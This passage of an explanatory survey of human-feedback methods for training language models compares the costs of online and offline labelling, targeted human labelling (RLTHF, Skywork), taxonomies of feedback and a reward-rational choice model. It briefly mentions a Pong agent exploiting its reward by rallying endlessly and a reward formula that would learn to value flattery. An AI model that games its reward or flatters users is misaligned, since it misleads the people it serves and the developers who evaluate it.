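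Most of the computing cost comes from GPUs sitting idle between rounds. Even if online training needed 90 times as much computing as the offline run, it would use only 1,800 of the 10,752 reserved GPU-hours. If the GPUs did other work between rounds, the break-even price before delay would fall to about $0.21. If 1,000 GPUs sat idle instead of eight, it would rise to about $23. A company training a large model therefore has a strong reason to collect labels in batches, even if that requires somewhat more labels.

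The result also depends on whether people's labels are as informative as the simulated raters' labels. If the online run needed 40,000 human labels, it would take 16 weeks and save only 160,000 labels. Before counting the cost of delay, the break-even price would rise to about $0.80 per label, so online collection would no longer save money at $0.70.

### Using fewer human judgements

Letting a model judge everything is cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues compared human and machine-labelled preference data with the same budget, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For $100, they could buy 76 human-labelled pairs or, at one to two cents each, thousands of machine-labelled ones. Most of the benefit of training on machine-labelled data came from the first few hundred dollars spent.

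For helpfulness, human-labelled data matched machine-labelled data only at a budget of $13,000, and for only two of the three models. For summaries, it never did. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the value of human judgement, because Banerjee and colleagues also changed who wrote the responses. The human-labelled summaries came from OpenAI's 2020 project, while a newer model wrote the machine-labelled ones. Another model judged the results, and its agreement with people was only moderate.

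Splitting the budget between the two kinds of data didn't help either. One model's summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons after mixed training, compared with 72% after training on the best machine-labelled data and 59% on the best human data. These mixtures didn't direct human effort to the difficult pairs.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, sent people the pairs that a model was most likely to get wrong:

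1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model learns from its choices.
2. The developers sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's labels.
3. They keep labels with strong agreement and reverse those with strong disagreement.
4. People label some of the doubtful pairs, starting with those most likely to be wrong.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, which count several times, and on the more reliable machine labels. The cycle then repeats.

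For example, if GPT-4o prefers the short boiler note and the reward model scores that note three points higher, the label probably fits the pattern in the rest of the data. If the two notes' scores are almost equal, a person should check the label.

With 6% of the human labels, accuracy on the HH-RLHF chats rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With 7%, accuracy on Reddit summaries rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the starting model:

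| Labels used for training | Win rate on chats | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted labels even beat a full set of human ones, which Xu and colleagues attribute to removing noisy examples. Labelling 100,000 pairs by hand at $1.30 each would cost $130,000, whereas having people label 6% of them would cost $7,800, plus about $1,000 for machine labels on the whole set at a cent each.

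However, the human labels came from existing datasets, so nobody had to judge a stream of difficult pairs. The 89.6% accuracy is also surprisingly high compared with an earlier study, in which a large reward model predicted only about 71% of choices in HH-RLHF. The test labels here were probably cleaner or easier to predict. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting human labels in about two batches, since smaller batches brought no clear benefit and required more GPU time and more waiting for labelers.

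Skywork also concentrated human effort where its reward model was weak. For every human-checked pair that the model got wrong, the researchers retrieved up to eight similar pairs for other language models to label. When the reward model was right with 90% confidence, they retrieved only one. They gave the labelling models similar human-labelled examples as a guide. After eight rounds, the reward model's average score was 83.0 with this guidance and 74.5 without it. People checked fewer than 500,000 of the final 26 million pairs, or under 2%.

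Starting from stored comparisons can also help an online learner. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) combines old preferences from raters of varying competence with new feedback. In a simplified choice problem, this reduced the losses from poor choices during learning. The method estimates each rater's competence and gives unreliable raters less influence.

### Why logged feedback still costs money

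Conversation logs need no paid raters, but developers have to find and check the useful parts. Suppose a company has a million follow-up messages. If a model classifies each for one cent and people check 2% of them at $0.50 each, the company spends $20,000. In one of the WildChat studies, about 18% of follow-ups contained clear praise or criticism. At that rate, the company gets 180,000 usable judgements for about $0.11 each, slightly more than Skywork's cheapest paid labels. The cent per message and the 2% check are assumptions, and long conversations could cost more.

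Skipping the cleaning can waste the data. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncleaned pairs to their starting set, the reward model barely improved. A poor filter can also introduce errors. People agreed with only 60% of the label reversals based on two older reward models together, but with 92% of those based on Skywork's own reward models, which were trained on the human-checked data.

Liu and colleagues give an example of how to divide a $50,000 budget, but their plan exceeds it. They spend $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and the other $25,000 on 500,000 guided machine labels, which leaves nothing for the several million automatically checked pairs they also include. At their assumed prices, $50,000 could instead buy 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 200,000 guided machine labels at $0.05 and 1.5 million automatic checks at $0.01.

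Cleaning a dataset, for example by removing duplicates, can't fix feedback that measures the wrong thing. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, where a joke may get more votes than a useful answer. All three did worse than before training, and neither restricting the topics nor filtering by score closed the gap with better human data.

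## What classifying methods by interface shows and hides

A Reddit vote and a paid rater's choice can both become a preference pair, even if the voter only liked a joke, so the format of the training data doesn't reliably show what the person did. Classifying methods by interface instead means sorting them by what the person sees, how they can respond and when the response reaches training. The three feedback channels are a simple version of this classification, and several surveys have proposed more detailed ones.

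### Sorting by what people do

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies feedback along nine dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to a paid rater's choice of the short boiler note over the friendly page, and to a tenant's thumbs-up click on a note.

| Dimension | Possible values | Rater's choice | Tenant's click |
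|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe or none | Evaluate | Evaluate |
| Expression | Explicit or implicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Engagement | Reactive (requested) or proactive (volunteered) | Reactive | Proactive |
| Relation to other outputs | Relative or absolute | Relative | Absolute |
| Content level | An output, a feature of it, or the feedback situation | An output | An output |
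| Actuality | Observed or hypothetical | Observed | Observed |
| Granularity in time | A step, a segment, an episode or overall behaviour | The whole note | The whole note |
| Number of choices | Two, several or unlimited | Two | Two |
| Exclusivity | The only training signal or one of several | Either | Either |

Metz and colleagues first drew five types of feedback and an initial list of dimensions from 18 papers on natural-language feedback. After adding 22 papers they had six dimensions, and after a final survey of 141 papers from 2008 to 2024 they had nine. They required the scheme to fit every paper and to classify significantly different approaches differently. Since they chose the dimensions to fit these papers, the good fit doesn't show that the scheme would suit new methods. They also tested the scheme by building software around it and interviewing experts.

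The same reading produced seven measures of feedback quality. Two concern the person, namely expressiveness (whether they can convey what they mean) and ease. Definiteness is how well the system can determine what it has measured and how uncertain the person was. Context independence is how little the answer depends on circumstances such as the model's behavior at the time. The other three concern the reward model. Precise feedback stays the same when someone asks again, unbiased feedback has no systematic error, and informative feedback gives the reward model new information.

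Many of the links that Metz and colleagues draw between dimensions and qualities are predictions. For example, they expect comparisons of observed outputs to be the most consistent feedback because people have few options and a clear reference. OpenAI's early experience fits this prediction, since raters' scores out of ten drifted and the researchers switched to asking them to choose the best of four.

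None of the nine dimensions separates online from offline feedback. A comparison of notes gets the same nine entries whether the notes came from the current policy or from a model retired last year. Actuality comes closest to separating them, but its two definitions conflict. The prose definition calls feedback "observed" if the person saw the behaviour. The formal definition also requires the behaviour to come from the policy in training, which excludes most stored comparisons.

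Kaufmann and colleagues use six similar attributes to describe eleven classes of feedback:

- **Seven that can train a reward model alone:** critiques of a single output, comparisons, marks showing where an attempt got better or worse, partial scoring rules, social reactions such as facial expressions, improvements to the system's behaviour, and natural language.
- **Two that can only supplement these:** emergency stops, and labels for the parts of a scene that matter.
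- **Two that teach the model which features to notice:** demonstrations in which one feature steadily increases or decreases, and questions about which two of three attempts are most alike.

Kaufmann and colleagues based their attributes on an earlier version of the framework by Metz and colleagues, so the similarity between the two schemes isn't independent support for either. The schemes still differ on ordinary cases. When a tenant writes "This never asks for a repair", Kaufmann and colleagues would call the feedback explicit, because the tenant gives it deliberately. Metz and colleagues list natural language as implicit, because a system has to interpret it before training, although they also define explicit feedback as deliberate. Counting "implicit feedback" papers under each scheme would therefore give different totals.

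### One formula for three kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice among options. The person may see the options, as in a comparison, or only have them in mind. If r(c) is the score of the output that option c leads to, the chance of choosing c is

P(c) = e^(b × r(c)) / (the sum of e^(b × r(c′)) over every option c′)

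The number b measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At b = 0 they choose at random, and as b grows they almost always choose the best. With b = 1, the formula covers these three cases:

- **A comparison.** The options are notes A and B. If A scores one point higher, the rater chooses it 73% of the time, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
- **A correction.** A tenant can leave a draft alone, shorten it or add a request for a repair, and the resulting notes score 0, 1 and 2. The tenant adds the request with probability e² / (1 + e + e²), or 67%.
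- **A demonstration.** The options are all the notes the tenant could write. If there were only ten, one scoring 3 and the rest 0, the tenant would write the best one 69% of the time.

The formula also shows why a correction can be more informative than a comparison. Suppose a developer thinks this tenant is equally likely to care most about the request (with the scores above) or about length (with shortening scoring 2 and the request 1). If the tenant prefers a note with the request to the original draft, the probability that the request matters most rises only to 55%, because both kinds of tenant would usually make that choice. If the tenant adds the request when they could have shortened the draft, that probability rises to 73%.

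That gain depends on the developer correctly guessing which options the tenant considered. If the tenant never thought of shortening the draft, the correction is no more informative than the comparison, and the developer's 73% should be 55%. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this risk arises whenever the options are only in the person's mind.

Their approach could also explain the virtual dog's ratings. They interpret punishment as the person choosing the behaviour they expected over the behaviour they saw, so someone who expected worse might praise the same step that someone who expected better would punish. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons became more useful later. A developer could therefore change the interface during training.

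The formula doesn't include who wrote the outputs or when the person judged them, so it treats a comparison from 2022 the same as one made today. It also models mistakes as random, so if someone approves of flattery that harms them, it counts flattery as something they value.

### Sorting by form and by how data arrive

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, an August 2026 survey that has not yet been peer-reviewed, groups feedback by its form. Ordinal feedback ranks outputs, cardinal feedback scores them, and linguistic feedback rewrites them or comments on them in words. The survey has separate dimensions for whether the exchange has several steps, who supplied the judgement and how much of the output the judgement covers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* instead groups methods around the written criteria that judges apply.

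*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) also analyses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators compared the same answers, scored their preferences and explained them. An annotator's choice alone held most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and scores and explanations added little. But the majority's choice is made up of such choices, so this test favours choices over scores and explanations. Explanations did help predict how strongly an annotator preferred one answer, although some of that improvement may only reflect phrases such as "much better".

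The survey also claims that written feedback explains disagreement between annotators. The analysis doesn't support this, because it predicted disagreement from the answers and didn't use the annotators' comments.

Liu and colleagues sort DPO methods by data, learning framework, constraints and model properties. Under learning framework, they distinguish offline learning from a fixed dataset, online learning from newly generated data, and active learning, in which the model selects the queries for annotators. These categories can overlap. Information-directed exploration, for example, is both online and active because it generates new responses and selects the most informative pair.

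#### The case against "online" and "offline"

Gao and colleagues object to sorting algorithms in this way. Surveys had often put reinforcement learning with a reward model in an online group and DPO in an offline one, which they think obscures how much the two have in common. In simplified form, both change the policy by

average over the answers in D of weight × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

D is the source of the answers, and the last term also appears in COACH and in Cursor Tab's policy gradient. The weight determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely. In DPO, it is positive for the preferred answer and negative for the rejected one. A method that imitates only correct answers gives wrong ones a weight of zero.

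In this formula, D can be either a file or a stream of new answers. Gao and colleagues therefore describe preference training as a single loop that can start in two ways: the policy writes answers that are judged immediately (online), or the developer takes a batch of answers with stored judgements (offline). The update that follows is the same, so DPO can run either way.

"Offline" doesn't describe the DPO algorithm, but the choice of algorithm can still affect how much fresh data helps. In the DeepMind experiment, a simpler loss removed the online advantage on the Chatbot Arena data.

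#### What the interface fixes

The unified view treats people, reward models and fixed rules alike as sources of feedback, so it also hides who has to be present, which anyone planning a project needs to know. A robot trainer who takes over the controls has to stay near the machine, and a rater who compares outputs between updates has to be available on schedule. If the comparisons are already stored, nobody has to be present once training starts. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this difference important enough to leave methods that need constant human presence out of their survey's main scope.

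The interface also limits what people can express. For example, when a bug reversed the reward at OpenAI, the raters had no emergency stop, which is one of the two supplementary classes. But the interface sets only an upper limit on the feedback used in training, because developers can discard some of what people express. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* notes that developers often reduce written critiques to a score or a preference pair before training.

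The interface also determines how soon a person can see the model's new mistakes. People can see them almost immediately with COACH, after about two hours with Cursor Tab, and after about a week in Anthropic's routine. With stored comparisons, nobody sees them until training ends.

### Ten methods in one table

The table places ten methods from earlier sections by the three questions that separate the channels.

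| Method | Whose outputs? | Who judges, and when? | Does the exchange continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The current learner's | An expert, after each round | No |
| DPO on stored comparisons | Usually an older or different model's | People, before training | No |
| Meta's online DPO for following instructions | The current policy's | A reward model, during training | No |
| COACH | The current policy's | A trainer, as the robot acts | Yes, through praise and blame |
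| Anthropic's weekly rounds | A recent policy's | Crowdworkers, between updates | Yes, within each chat |
| Imitation learning from language feedback | An existing model's | Annotators, before training | No; a model writes the revision |
| CollabLLM with online DPO | The current policy's | A simulated user and scoring models, during training | Yes, but not with a person |
| RLHI with personas | The current policy's | A reward model, during training, guided by users' old messages | Only before training |
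| RLTHF | Stored ones | GPT-4o first, then people for doubtful pairs as the reward model improves | No |
| Cursor Tab | The current policy's | Users, as they work | No |

A single label misclassifies both RLHI with personas and RLTHF, in opposite ways. RLHI uses online DPO, and "online" is accurate for the answers, which the policy writes during training. But its information about users comes from messages they sent long before, and no user sees the new answers. If a tenant used to ask for short notes and now wants detailed ones, the method can't detect the change.

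RLTHF works on a fixed set of outputs, as offline methods do, but it is designed for people to label doubtful pairs between training cycles, and their labels affect which pairs they see next. They could therefore apply a new standard to old outputs. Gao and colleagues mention this combination of new judgements and old outputs as possible but rare. In the published test, however, the human labels also came from existing datasets.

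Neither label shows whether people took part. The DPO in *OffSeeker* is labelled "offline", just like DPO on human comparisons, but a language model scored the agent's attempts for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality.

### What the interface predicts

A method's interface does not determine its cost, scale or reliability. DAgger and Cursor Tab have nearly the same answers to the three questions: people respond to the current policy's outputs during training, and no exchange follows. Yet DAgger needs an expert to supply the right action at every step, while Tab learns from a yes or no from people who are working anyway.

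A method's interface predicts when a developer pays for feedback and whether the computers have to wait for people. It is much less useful for predicting the price of a judgement, which also depends on how hard the outputs are to judge and how expert the rater is, even when the screen and buttons are the same.

**Scale.** Feedback from product users can grow with the product, whereas one trainer can watch only a limited number of robots. How much feedback arrives also depends on whether people have to respond. A programmer who sees a Tab suggestion either accepts it or doesn't, so every suggestion produces a judgement. But Meta's users added hearts to very few replies. The three questions don't capture this difference, though the engagement dimension from Metz and colleagues partly does. They point out that a volunteered thumbs-up probably signals an unusually strong reaction, and that silence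 can mean agreement when people are free to object.

**Reliability.** The interface mainly predicts whether a judge can see new mistakes. For example, a new comparison could have corrected the Pong agent that rallied endlessly. Whether the correction would be right depends on factors other than the interface.

How much online feedback collection helps depends partly on the task. In OpenAI's early experiment, it helped with summaries but barely with story style. The outputs people see also matter. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a robotics study in which choosing the best of the system's top five options was much more informative than choosing the best of a random set, although people picked one option from a list in both cases.

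Replacing the rater can change how reliable the ratings are, even if the new rater sees the same material and does the same task. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 replaces a human expert, writing detailed comments on short stories and then scoring them out of 100. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of four to five points. If two stories deserved scores four points apart and the errors were independent, grading each once would put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. A human expert using the same form might be more or less consistent, and might care about different things.

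The reward can also change what a model learns from the same interface. For example, Cursor dealt with Composer's broken tool calls by changing how it scored them, without needing a new kind of response from users.
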